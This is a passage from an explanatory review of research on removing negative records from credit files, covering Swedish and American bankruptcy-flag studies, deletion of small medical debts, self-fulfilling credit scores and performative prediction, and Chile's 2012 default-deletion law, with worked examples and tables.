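Before removal, 87.5 percent of the Chapter 13 filers had wage earnings. Three years later, that share was 0.2 percentage points higher than it would have been without removal. The data rule out gains of more than about 0.4 points in the share with wage earnings and more than 0.4 percent in earnings. Self-employment rose by 0.1 points from 5.6 percent, which could be chance. Card limits, by contrast, rose by almost half over the same three years in the Equifax sample.

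Removing a flag could have no overall effect on employment because two opposite effects cancel out. Employers might want to hire more of these people, while the people might choose to work less because they can now borrow through a bad month. But that combination should have raised wages, and wages did not rise. Dobbie and colleagues also found no effect on employment in groups whose credit limits barely changed, so they had little new credit that might lead them to work less.

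When Dobbie and colleagues divided the sample into eight groups by sex, race and age, only white men in their thirties showed a statistically significant gain, of 0.8 points from a base of 91.1 percent. The effect of removing a flag was about the same during the 2008 to 2011 slump as in the boom before it. For comparison, they cite Dobbie and Song's earlier finding that Chapter 13 bankruptcy protection raised recipients' employment by 6.8 points over five years, even with the flag that came with it.

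Dobbie and colleagues add that three years may be too short to show the full effect because people rarely change jobs. They also studied only bankruptcy flags, and a recent default or a debt in collection might matter more to an employer.

### New businesses and movement between jobs

Total employment can stay flat while many people move in and out of work. Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2017), in *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Employment, Earnings and Entrepreneurship*, looked for this movement. They linked TransUnion files to job records from 11 American states and to the tax returns of sole traders, and followed about 220,000 former bankrupts between 2001 and 2007.

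The study found that the total number of self-employed people did not change after flag removal, but the share of people entering self-employment each year rose by about 0.16 percentage points and the share leaving rose by about 0.17 points. The share with a formal job, meaning one covered by unemployment insurance, rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on whether a job had to pay at least $5,000 or $1,000 a year to count. The estimates for movement into formal jobs are less stable. With the $5,000 threshold, the share of people moving into formal jobs each year rose by 0.24 points in the year of removal, but with the $1,000 threshold, the change was not statistically significant.

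People who found a formal job after losing the flag earned about $1,800 a year more than people who found one two years before losing it. They were also 1.5 points more likely to work for a firm with at least 1,000 employees, and more of them went into shops and services, where staff often handle payments. Large firms run credit checks more often than small ones. In a survey that Herkenhoff and colleagues cite, 45 percent of firms with 2,500 to 24,999 employees ran them, compared with 25 percent of firms with 100 to 499. They consider this supportive but not conclusive evidence that credit checks had kept these people out of such jobs, because their data do not record the checks. Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2016), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that the pattern would fit if employers believed people who had been bankrupt were 3.8 percent less productive than other workers.

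Credit could also lead to better jobs without any change in what employers see. *How credit constraints impact job finding rates, sorting & aggregate output* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole) found that extra credit worth a tenth of their former annual earnings let people who had lost their jobs search for 0.15 to 3 weeks longer. They then earned more and worked for more productive firms. The former bankrupts who found formal jobs did not borrow more than others, which counts against this explanation. But people choose when to change jobs, so those who moved after the flag was removed may differ from those who moved before.

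Dobbie and colleagues criticise the method behind the job-flow results, which uses people's own earlier trends to predict what would have happened had the flag stayed. When they estimated movements in and out of work with both this method and their own, the results differed greatly. Their own method suggested that people without a job were about 0.2 percentage points more likely to find one after removal, from a base of 1.7 percent. But their two groups had not followed parallel trends before removal, so they do not trust that result either. Herkenhoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their estimate of exits from self-employment, which were already changing before the flags were removed.

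In reply, Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2021), in *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Self-Employment and Entrepreneurship*, point out that Dobbie and colleagues had to infer the removal dates in their job data from court filing dates. TransUnion files show that many flags were removed in years other than the seventh and tenth, and wrong dates push an estimate towards zero. But Dobbie and colleagues had checked the timing in Equifax files and found that nearly all flags were removed on schedule. Even if half of the dates were wrong, and the misdated people showed no effect, a true gain of 3 points would appear as about 1.5, well above 0.4, the largest gain consistent with the data. Dating errors therefore cannot account for the gap between the American and Swedish results.

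The 2021 paper focuses on people who start businesses. The share who owned a firm with employees for at least two years rose by 0.05 percentage points after removal, an increase of about a quarter from its earlier level of 0.2 percent. These owners borrowed about $40,000 more than similar owners had two years before removal, three-quarters of it through mortgages. The credit files do not record what the money was for, so some of it may have gone toward buying a house. Entry into self-employment more broadly rose only in the year of removal, then fell back.

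These results are consistent with the Swedish fall in self-employment. The Swedish pawnshop customers who gave up self-employment seem to have been working for themselves because nobody would hire them. The Americans most likely to become self-employed after their flags were removed already had higher credit scores and unused credit, and could then borrow more.

### Why Sweden and the United States differ

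| | Bos and colleagues | Dobbie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Pawnshop borrowers in Sweden | Former bankrupts in the United States |
| Record removed | Last arrear of any kind | Chapter 13 bankruptcy |
| Age of record at removal | 3 years to 3 years 8 months | 7 years |
| What an employer can see | Whether the person has any arrear | Credit report, usually without a score |
| Share with any wage before removal | 79 percent | 87.5 percent |
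| Gain in that share | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |

Dobbie and colleagues favour an explanation based on how rare flags are. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8 percent of American households were late on a debt payment, while only 0.6 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent on another loan. If flags are also rarer in Sweden, a flag would be a much worse sign there. But these surveys are a poor measure of flags. Swedish flags for arrears also cover parking fines and tax bills, and Bos and Nakamura's figures imply that more than 2 percent of people received a new flag every two months. The American survey counts late payments, which are far more common than bankruptcies. Rarity may be part of the explanation, but these numbers do not show how large a part.

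The age of the record probably matters too. Swedish employers could no longer see defaults from three or four years earlier, while American employers could no longer see bankruptcies from seven years earlier, which they might reasonably have ignored anyway. However, Dobbie and colleagues cite a 2010 survey of human resources managers in which 33 percent said the most influential credit history goes back up to six or seven years, and another 25 percent looked back further. Neither study varies age enough to separate its effect from the other differences between the countries.

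Employers in the two countries also get different information. A Swedish employer gets a yes or no and cannot tell a parking fine from a string of unpaid loans. An American employer gets a report that lists the debts, and usually asks for it late. In the same survey, only 2 percent of the employers who ran credit checks did so at the first screening, and 58 percent after making an offer. By then the employer has interviewed the applicant and knows much more about them. That fits another finding by Dobbie and colleagues, that a hidden bankruptcy flag barely predicts who will keep a new job.

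The largest difference between the studies may be the people they covered. Most of the American sample already had work, and everyone in it had completed a bankruptcy case, so they had less to gain from losing a flag. The Swedish sample supports this explanation, because its better-educated pawnshop customers gained nothing. Bos and colleagues also saw little gain among people who had been out of work for most of the previous three years, perhaps because employers already held the long gap against them. If so, a flag does most harm to people who are close to getting a job and have little else to show an employer. The American data support this only weakly, because Dobbie and colleagues distrust their estimate that people without a job gained slightly.

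### Moving house and changing jobs

Swedish landlords commonly check a tenant's credit record, so a flag could keep people from moving. Bos and colleagues found that people with the shorter retention period were 1.2 percentage points more likely to move to another area, from a base of 7.7 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Among those who did not own a home, the increase was 1.6 points, still only weakly significant. The 2018 abstract lists lower mobility among the effects of a flag, but the 2016 estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. They also leave out moves within the same area, which a landlord's refusal might be most likely to prevent.

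People who can move house more easily can also move to where the jobs are, which could explain some of the Swedish employment gain. To estimate the most that moving could explain, Bos and colleagues counted only moves by people whose employment status also changed. A shorter retention period raised these moves by 0.8 points. If every one of them had caused the change in employment, moving would account for 0.8 of the 3.0-point gain, or 27 percent. The true share is probably lower, since some people move because they have found a job.

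In the United States, Dobbie and colleagues checked only whether removing a flag led people to move to another state, and found no effect. The rise in mortgages after the financial crisis suggests that some former bankrupts bought homes, but a person can have a mortgage without having moved.

Evidence on moves between jobs is also thin. Bos and colleagues could not see what kind of employer people worked for, because Statistics Sweden would not link that information to credit files. Dobbie and colleagues found that employment in finance, where credit checks are most common, rose by 0.08 percentage points from a base of 4.2 percent, but here too the two groups were already on different paths before removal. Herkenhoff and colleagues found moves to larger firms, but only by comparing people who had chosen to change jobs at different times. None of the three teams had records of individual job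 or rental applications, so they could not measure how often a flag led an employer or landlord to reject an applicant.

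## How much accuracy do lenders lose without old records?

Deleting a record makes lenders' predictions worse only if the record holds information that the rest of the file does not. Economists have tested this by checking whether people with hidden flags default more than others with the same score, and by building credit models with and without a type of record. They found that an old bankruptcy still predicts late payments but hardly predicts whether someone will keep a job, and that unpaid medical bills add almost no information. A low score can cause some of the defaults it predicts, which is a problem for all these measurements.

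### What a record adds to a prediction

The incremental predictive value of a record is how much it improves a prediction once all other available data are already in use. A record can predict default well by itself and still have an incremental value of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of people who have missed card payments go on to default, against 5 percent of people who have not, and that an unpaid hospital bill makes no difference within either group. Suppose also that 60 percent of people with an unpaid hospital bill have missed card payments, against 20 percent of everyone else. People with the bill then default at a rate of

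0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26 percent,

and everyone else at 12 percent. A lender that looked only at hospital bills would find them useful, but a lender that could already see card payments would learn nothing from them.

To measure incremental value, researchers take credit files from one date and find out who defaulted over the next two years or so. They set some of these people aside as a test group, fit a model to the rest using every variable, and fit it again without the record in question. Both models then predict the outcomes of the test group:

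incremental value = error without the record − error with the record.

The test group is necessary because adding a variable to a model almost never worsens its fit to the people in its training data, even if the variable is just random numbers. Economists have used this method on American medical debts and on defaults deleted in Chile.

How much accuracy lenders lose can depend on how researchers measure it. One common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Another measure, squared error, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while squared error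 depends on the probabilities themselves.

### Bankruptcies that lenders can no longer see

Dobbie and colleagues used hidden flags to measure what an expired bankruptcy would still add to a credit score. They took Chapter 13 filers who had just lost their flags and randomly chosen people who had never gone bankrupt, about a million people in all, and estimated

late(i,t) = β(t)·(1 if hidden flag) + γ·(1 if already late) + f(credit score) + error.

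Here late(i,t) is 1 if person i has fallen at least 30 days behind at any point up to quarter t. Because f lets the average outcome vary freely with the score, β(t) compares people with the same score, whom a lender relying on the score would treat alike.

They ran a similar test for employment on 1.25 million people who had just started a job. They controlled for industry and starting wage instead of the credit score, and also for sex, race and age.

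| Outcome | Rate after 3 years, no bankruptcy | Gap for hidden flags after 1 year | Gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late on a credit card | 19.3% | +1.6 points | +5.2 points |
| Late on a mortgage | 11.7% | +5.4 points | +11.1 points |
| Still in the same job | 35.2% | −2.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Employed anywhere | 83.9% | −1.7 points | 0.0 points |

Hidden flags were thus associated with 27 percent more card delinquency and almost twice as much mortgage delinquency over three years. New lenders could not see these flags, so their reaction to the flags cannot have caused the late payments. But some people may still have had costlier debts from the seven years when the flags were visible and credit was expensive.

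The test probably overstates what a careful lender loses. It holds the score constant, but many lenders also use the rest of the file and the applicant's income, which may reveal some of the same risk. The equation also does not control for whether people had a mortgage, so some of the mortgage gap could arise because more former bankrupts had one to fall behind on.

Former bankrupts did slightly worse at keeping jobs in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Dobbie and colleagues argue that a real difference in productivity would have lasted. However, staying in a job is a crude measure of performance and would not reveal much about rare events such as theft by a cashier, which some employers worry about when they check credit.

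An employer would struggle to discover any of this from its own hiring. A credit check costs about $10 to $15, and Dobbie and colleagues point out that an employer would need to follow a very large number of otherwise identical workers to learn that the check wasn't worth the price. A card company with millions of accounts can easily run that kind of test.

### One borrower and a thousand

A gap of 5.2 points is large for one borrower but small for a lender's whole portfolio, because few applicants have a hidden flag. Suppose 1,000 people with the same score apply for a card and 50 of them have one. The expected number who fall behind within three years is

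950 × 0.193 + 50 × 0.245 ≈ 196,

compared with 193 if nobody had a hidden flag. The delinquency rate rises from 19.3 to about 19.6 percent. The same calculation for mortgages gives a rise from 11.7 to about 12.3 percent.

If the lender could see the flags and refused all 50 people a card because of them, it would avoid about 12 late payers but also turn away about 38 people who would have paid on time.

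General measures of accuracy barely register such a record. Since all 1,000 applicants have the same score, the score alone gives an AUC of 0.5 within this group. About 6.3 percent of the late payers have a hidden flag, against 4.7 percent of the others, so ranking flagged people as riskier raises the AUC to

0.5 + (0.063 − 0.047) / 2 = 0.508.

Hiding old flags raises a lender's delinquency rate more when more of its applicants have them. If a lender specialises in people with weak credit and 300 of its 1,000 applicants have a hidden flag, the rate reaches about 20.9 percent. The share of applicants with hidden flags can also rise after a deletion, because people with newly clean files apply more often, as they did in Sweden.

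### Medical debts under $500

In April 2023, the American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical collections under $500. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compares people on either side of that cutoff. It sorts 272,490 people who had at least one medical debt in collection in spring 2022 by the size of their largest one. Someone whose largest debt was $490 would lose every medical entry, while someone whose largest was $510 would keep at least that one.

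This regression discontinuity works only if people near $500 could not choose which side of the cutoff they fell on. Hospitals set the bills, and the bureaus announced the plan only two weeks before the date of the 2022 data. People trying to escape reporting would also have bunched just below $500, but Duarte and colleagues found slight bunching just above it. Their results barely changed when they left those people out.

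By 2024, people just below the cutoff had 0.30 fewer medical collections on file than people just above it, a reduction of 61 percent. Duarte and colleagues found no measurable gain in credit scores, borrowing or repayment, then or a year later. With 95 percent confidence, they could rule out that scores rose by more than 5.5 points, that total credit balances rose by more than 5 percent, or that the share of card limits people used fell by more than 2.7 percentage points. The bankruptcy estimates are much less precise, and they could not rule out a reduction of as much as 37 percent.

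These limits are looser than they look. Most medical debts above $500 had also left people's files by 2024, so the two groups differed by less than a third of one collection per person. Simple scaling puts the limit on the gain in balances per deleted collection at about 17 percent, not 5 percent. The study used VantageScore, which had stopped counting medical debts three months before the deletion, so the deletion could affect it only indirectly. FICO scores still counted them.

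Many of these people also had other debts in collection. The average person in the sample had 3.5 collections in 2022, of which about 1.6 were medical debts under $500. As with Musto's lowest-scoring filers, removing one bad entry may do little when others remain. Duarte and colleagues therefore looked separately at people whose collections were all medical. They used 2.8 percentage points less of their card limits after deletion, but the result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the eight outcomes tested.

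In an earlier experiment by Kluender and colleagues, which Duarte and colleagues discuss, forgiving medical debts did raise scores by 13.8 points for people whose reported collections were all medical. That experiment predates the change to VantageScore. Older scoring formulas counted medical and other collections together, so deleting a hospital bill could raise a score even if the bill did not help predict risk.

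### Models with and without medical debt

Duarte and colleagues built credit models that provide stronger evidence. They used the 2019 files of more than 2.4 million people to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a loan or card in 2020 or 2021, and kept a tenth of the people for testing. They used XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The full model had 48 variables, including the number and total size of medical debts below and above $500. They then refitted it without the medical debts below $500, and again without any medical debts.

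They judged the models mainly by precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted defaulters who did default, and recall is the share of actual defaulters whom the model identified. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Measure | All 48 variables | No medical debts under $500 | No medical debts at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
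| Recall | 0.454 | 0.453 | 0.454 |
| F1 score | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.562 |
| Share of non-defaulters predicted to default | 2.47% | 2.43% | 2.47% |

Credit models are almost equally accurate with and without medical debts. Duarte and colleagues found that medical debts predicted default on their own, but the link shrank by 60 to 80 percent once they added standard information from the credit file. Rarity cannot explain the result, because 16 percent of people had a medical collection on file in 2019. The result was the same with a traditional credit model, which uses separate logistic regressions for people with serious past problems, thin files and clean files.

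Precision, recall and F1 can miss changes in risk that matter to lenders. The models classified someone as a defaulter only if their estimated risk was above 50 percent, so a debt that raised it from 10 to 12 percent would not change any of these figures. Lenders often refuse people at much lower levels of risk. But the AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff, stayed at 0.905 when Duarte and colleagues removed the small debts. Their predictions covered pandemic years, when relief programmes let many borrowers pause payments, so the results might differ in ordinary years.

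Medical debts are also an unusual kind of record, because many are wrong or are bills that an insurer should have paid. A model that loses no accuracy without them could still lose a lot without recent card defaults, and the hidden flag test shows that even a seven-year-old bankruptcy adds some accuracy to a credit score.

### Noise in thin files

Removing the small medical debts left overall accuracy unchanged, but it moved the predicted risk of about one person in ten by more than 2 percentage points. Duarte and colleagues found that people whose predicted risk fell after the deletion had had about as many of these debts as people whose predicted risk rose. If the debts were informative, the first group should have had more. Both groups had lower incomes and scores than people whose predictions hardly changed.

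To check whether this was noise, they added a column of random numbers to the model and then removed it. The predictions shifted in almost the same pattern. When they instead removed the variables for length of credit history, which do predict default, the model reclassified younger people with short histories as safer, as expected.

A useless variable hardly affects a model's prediction for someone with a long credit file, because the file contains plenty of reliable information. With a thin file, the model may give weight to a chance pattern in the training data, so a small hospital bill can raise or lower the person's predicted risk for no good reason. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that VantageScore predicted later default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants.

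An earlier version of *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* used the same sorting to look for harm to other borrowers. If lenders' models behaved like the economists' model, people whose predicted risk rose after the deletion should have lost some access to credit. The study found no sign that they did. But if the changes in predicted risk were mostly noise, different lenders' models would raise the predicted risk of different people, and this test would be unlikely to detect harm.

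### The ruling on larger medical debts

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to remove all medical debts from the credit reports that lenders see. Two trade associations sued. One of them, the Cornerstone Credit Union League, argued that the rule would make lending models "less predictive" and lead credit unions to lend to people who could not afford the loans. The Bureau, by then under new leadership, joined the associations in asking the court to strike down the rule.

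On 11 July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held in *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows bureaus to report medical debts, and lenders to use them, as long as codes hide the provider and the treatment. The court mentioned the claim about prediction only when deciding whether the associations had the right to sue, so the ruling does not settle the question of accuracy.

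The bureaus still delete debts under $500 under their own policy. Several states have also restricted the reporting of medical debt. In *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, an article for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, Wu (2026) discusses whether the federal act overrides those state laws.

### Scores that cause defaults

A lower score may make a borrower more likely to default, because they may pay more interest, get a smaller credit limit or fail to refinance an old loan. The tests above don't account for this effect. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured it in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, using a quirk in the scoring rules.

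When someone applies for a loan, the lender's request for their file leaves an entry called an inquiry, and more inquiries mean a lower score. To avoid penalizing people who compare lenders, the scoring formula counts inquiries within 14 days as one. If one person applies to two lenders 14 days apart and another applies to two lenders 15 days apart, their credit reports look the same, but the second person's score counts an extra inquiry.

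Duarte and Fonseca found that the extra inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative flags. They estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default in this group is self-fulfilling. By that estimate, if a borrower in this group has a lower score than another and is 10 percentage points more likely to default, the lower score itself causes at least 1.3 of those percentage points.

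An effect of 3.2 percentage points is surprisingly large. In Dobbie and colleagues' data, a rise of about nine points in the score lowered the predicted chance of default by only 2.6 percentage points, so a five-point difference in score would predict a gap of about 1.4. The estimate from the 14-day rule is more than twice that, although the score and the sample are different. A small drop in score may do unusual harm if it puts people below a lender's cutoff just as they are applying. The result also depends on people not timing their applications around the 14-day limit. If better-informed borrowers do so, some of the gap would reflect existing differences between borrowers.

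Such a large effect is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on flag removal. If losing five points causes this many defaults, gaining 9 to 15 points when a flag is removed should prevent some. Yet Musto found that former bankrupts missed more payments after their scores rose. One possible reason is that a higher score brings offers of new debt, which can offset the benefit of better terms. Someone already shopping for a loan will probably borrow anyway, so a lower score mainly makes that loan more expensive.

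### Why accuracy can reward a harmful score

Duarte and Fonseca also show that a scoring company's incentives depend on how it measures success. A company that wants accurate forecasts has a reason to limit the defaults its scores cause, but one that wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters does not, because those defaults make the separation look better.

In an invented example, a lender has 900 borrowers without flags, 5 percent of whom default, and 100 with flags, 20 percent of whom would default if the lender treated everyone alike. The lender charges the flagged borrowers more, which raises their default rate to 25 percent.

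| | Flagged borrowers default at 20% | Flagged borrowers default at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among 1,000 borrowers | 65 | 70 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0615 |

The five extra defaults all fall on people the model had already ranked as risky, so the AUC improves. Squared error gets worse even if the lender updates its forecast to 25 percent. When a forecast p matches the true default rate, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which rises until p reaches one half, so the error is higher at 25 percent than at 20 percent.

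Computer scientists study this kind of feedback under the name performative prediction, which means prediction that changes the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that charges a risky applicant more interest and so makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ has to fit a fixed set of data. In their theory, the data depend on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using model θ, and define the model's performative risk as its average error on those cases:

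PR(θ) = average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ).

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models on the latest cases. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that fits the data that results from its use, which they call a performatively stable model. One condition is that a small change to the model changes people's outcomes only a little.

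A stable model can still do harm. Their example is a biased coin, which translates into credit as follows. Let X be 1 for people with a flag and −1 for people without one. The model forecasts a default rate of ½ + θX, and the true rate is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Before anyone uses a model, people with flags default at a rate of 60 percent, so the first model forecasts 60. Using it pushes the true rate to 62 percent. The retrained model forecasts 62, which pushes the rate to 62.4, and the process settles at

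θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.125.

The forecast and the true rate are now both 62.5 percent. Anyone who checks the forecasts against outcomes will find them correct on average, although the model causes 2.5 percentage points of the default rate.

The model with the lowest squared error in this example overstates the risk. It has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.167, so it forecasts that 66.7 percent of people with flags will default, while 63.3 percent do. Overstating the risk lowers the error because it moves outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. Minimizing squared error therefore discourages self-fulfilling defaults only when risky borrowers start with a default probability below one half, as most do.

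*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that a model can influence the outcomes it predicts and still make predictions that no efficient statistical test can tell apart from the true outcomes. A model's accuracy after it goes into use therefore cannot show that it did no harm. People's responses to a model can also make it less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their finances to get past a credit model until the model no longer works.

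The defaults that a score causes also enter the data for the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a model in use influences its surroundings and the results become training data. If lenders' reactions to a visible flag cause defaults, comparing models with and without the flag counts those defaults as part of the flag's predictive value. Deletion would then seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. The hidden flag test largely avoids this problem because new lenders cannot react to a flag they cannot see.

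In a parallel example from medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited most go untreated and die sooner. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC.

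Conversely, a useful model may look worse after it goes into use. Suppose the lender with 100 flagged borrowers offered them easier payment plans instead of higher interest, and their default rate fell from 20 to 10 percent. Total defaults would drop from 65 to 55, but the AUC would fall from 0.61 to 0.54.

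## Who pays when old defaults are hidden?

When a flag disappears, lenders cannot tell the person who had it from others with similar files, so those others may face higher prices or get less credit. The size of their loss varies widely between studies. When Chile hid the defaults of a fifth of its adults at once, bank borrowing fell overall, and poorer people who had never defaulted lost the most. When American credit bureaus removed court judgments and tax liens in 2017, credit moved between groups without a measurable change in the total. Routine removal of old bankruptcy flags in the United States seems to cost other car buyers about $1.03 for each dollar that former bankrupts gain.

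### A pool of a hundred borrowers

Take 100 people who each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. A lender expects to lose 5 percent of what it lends to 80 of them and 15 percent of what it lends to the other 20, who have an old default. To keep the sums simple, suppose the interest rate only has to equal the expected loss. If the lender can see the defaults, it charges the two groups 5 and 15 percent. If a law hides the defaults, it charges everyone

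(80 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 100 = 7 percent.

Each safe borrower now pays $20 more and each risky borrower pays $80 less. The safe group's extra payments and the risky group's savings both total $1,600, so the law has moved money from safe borrowers to risky ones with no net loss.

Now suppose that for ten of the safe borrowers the loan is worth only $60. They would have taken it at 5 percent but refuse it at 7. The rate for the remaining 90 people rises to

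(70 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 90 ≈ 7.2 percent.

The 70 safe borrowers who stay pay about $1,556 more in total, which is what the 20 risky borrowers gain. The ten who left lose $10 each, because the loan was worth $60 to them and cost $50 to provide. Nobody receives that $100, so surplus, the total gain from trade to borrowers and lenders, falls by about six cents for each dollar the risky borrowers gain.

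Pooling can also reduce total surplus by causing too much borrowing. A person with an old default who values the loan at $100 would refuse it at 15 percent but accept it at 7.2 percent. The lender expects to lose $150 on a loan worth $100 to the borrower, and the other borrowers cover that loss.

Total lending can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many safe borrowers leave and how many risky ones join. Measuring how many safe borrowers leave is hard. People whose flags are removed are easy to find, but nothing changes in the files of those who pay for the removal, so researchers need another way to identify them.

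### Chile hides 2.8 million people's defaults

In February 2012, Chile's Law 20,575 made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled no more than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. It covered about 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults. Press reports linked the law to the earthquake of February 2010, which had pushed some people into financial trouble. Congress had passed a similar law in 2002. Both laws deleted records only once, and the bureaus kept recording new defaults.

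Liberman, Neilson and colleagues studied the 2012 law in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2019), using monthly records of every bank borrower in Chile, about 5.6 million people. After the law, the banking regulator still told each bank about a customer's defaults at other banks, but banks could no longer see unpaid department store cards, utility bills or bounced cheques. Department stores, which issued more cards than banks did, could no longer see any defaults except their own.

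The economists first estimated how the deletion changed the risk that a bank would assign to each customer. They used random forests, each of which averaged the predictions of 150 decision trees built from random selections of variables. The forests predicted whether a person who took out new credit would add to their unpaid bank debts in the next six months. One version used the credit bureau's default records along with bank data such as balances, recent borrowing and credit lines. The other used only the bank data. For the main analysis, they trained both versions on data from December 2009 so that neither the deletion nor banks' response to it could influence the predictions.

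Overall accuracy fell only slightly. In one set of tests on people outside the training data, the typical probability the forests assigned to the actual outcome fell from about 74.5 to 73.7 percent. Predictions for individuals changed much more. Predicted default risk rose for 89 percent of people without a recorded default, by 29 percent on average across the group, and fell for 95 percent of people with one, by 32 percent on average.

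Liberman and colleagues called the percentage change in a person's predicted default their exposure to the deletion, and sorted borrowers into three groups.

| Group | Change in predicted default | Share of observations | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers | Up by 15 percent or more | 53% | −6.4% |
| Little changed | Less than 15 percent either way | 32% | Comparison group |
| Winners | Down by 15 percent or more | 16% | +11.8% |

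A difference-in-differences analysis compared the winners and the losers with the group whose predicted risk had hardly changed. Over the six months after the deletion, each winner borrowed about 17,000 pesos ($34) more than they otherwise would have, and each loser borrowed about 14,000 pesos ($28) less. Because there were 2.1 million losers and only 608,000 winners, total new borrowing by the two groups fell by about 20 billion pesos ($40 million), or 3.5 percent.

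A simpler comparison would have given the opposite impression, because people with deleted defaults borrowed 46 percent more relative to people without defaults. That figure combines the gains of the first group with the losses of the second, so it would be large even if the first group gained nothing and the second borrowed much less. The studies of American flag removals also compare people who lose a flag with others, but each removal involves too few people at once to affect the comparison group much.

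Interest rates moved in the same direction. The median rate on small consumer loans rose by 5.3 percentage points after the deletion, from a base of 26 percent, and reached almost 35 percent within a year. Rates on large loans did not change. Most new loans go to people without defaults, so the median mainly reflects their rates. However, this is only a before-and-after comparison, and Liberman and colleagues had no data on individual borrowers' rates.

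### How far to trust the total

The 3.5 percent figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that borrowing in the three groups would have moved in parallel without the law, as it did in the year before. The second is that the deletion did not affect the comparison group. If banks had moved money from the losers to customers whose risk they could still judge well, the comparison group would have borrowed more, and the true fall in the total would be smaller than 3.5 percent.

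Liberman and colleagues tested the second assumption by comparing people whose defaults were within 250,000 pesos of the 2.5 million peso limit. The law hid the records of people below the limit but not of people above it. Among people whose predicted risk hardly changed, the two groups borrowed the same amounts after the deletion. Among those whose predicted risk fell sharply, people below the limit borrowed about 26,000 pesos more than people above it.

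This supports the assumption only for people with large defaults. The test does not cover the better-off people with clean records who make up much of the comparison group, and a cautious bank might have shifted its lending to them.

Losers might also have borrowed elsewhere. Department stores charged a median rate of 45 percent on their cards, against 31 percent for bank consumer loans just after the deletion, so few people had a reason to switch. Public totals for store cards show no sudden change in early 2012. Stores had lost more information than banks, so their customers without defaults may also have paid for the deletion. No individual records exist to check this.

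### Why the losers resemble the winners

A deletion changes a person's predicted risk only if the rest of their data leaves room for doubt. Consider three invented bank customers. Pablo and Marta both rent, have short histories and owe a few hundred dollars. Pablo once failed to pay a department store and Marta never has. With the store default visible, the bank puts Pablo's risk at 12 percent and Marta's at 4. Elena has a mortgage and ten years of steady payments, and the bank puts her risk at 1 percent. If there are three people like Marta for every Pablo, hiding the store default gives them all a risk of

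(3 × 4 + 12) / 4 = 6 percent.

Elena's stays at 1 percent, because her other records already separate her from people like Pablo. Helping Pablo therefore hurts Marta, because the bank can no longer tell the two of them apart.

The Chilean data fit this account. About 25 percent of people with the largest falls in predicted risk came from well-off backgrounds, as did about 25 percent of those with the largest rises. Among people whose predicted risk rose only slightly, the share was over 60 percent. The effect on borrowing was largest for poorer people. Banks had recorded the social class of only a tenth of their customers, so Liberman and colleagues predicted it for the rest. Similar data went into predicting both class and risk, so the pattern may look somewhat sharper than it is.

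A law meant to help poorer people can thus reduce lending to other poor people who have paid their bills. This follows from pooling, so it holds even if the economists mismeasured the total. It also applies to records other than defaults. Liberman and colleagues simulated a ban on using gender and found that 98 percent of the people whose predicted default would rise noticeably were women. Women had repaid slightly better than men with similar records, so hiding gender would make them look riskier. The researchers estimated that total borrowing would hardly change, because predicted risk would move by less than 15 percent for 87 percent of people.

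The researchers also simulated hiding defaults at banks along with those in the bureaus' files. In the simulation, winners borrowed 25 percent more and losers 18 percent less, and total borrowing fell by 42 billion pesos, about twice the actual drop.

### What a 66 percent larger loss means

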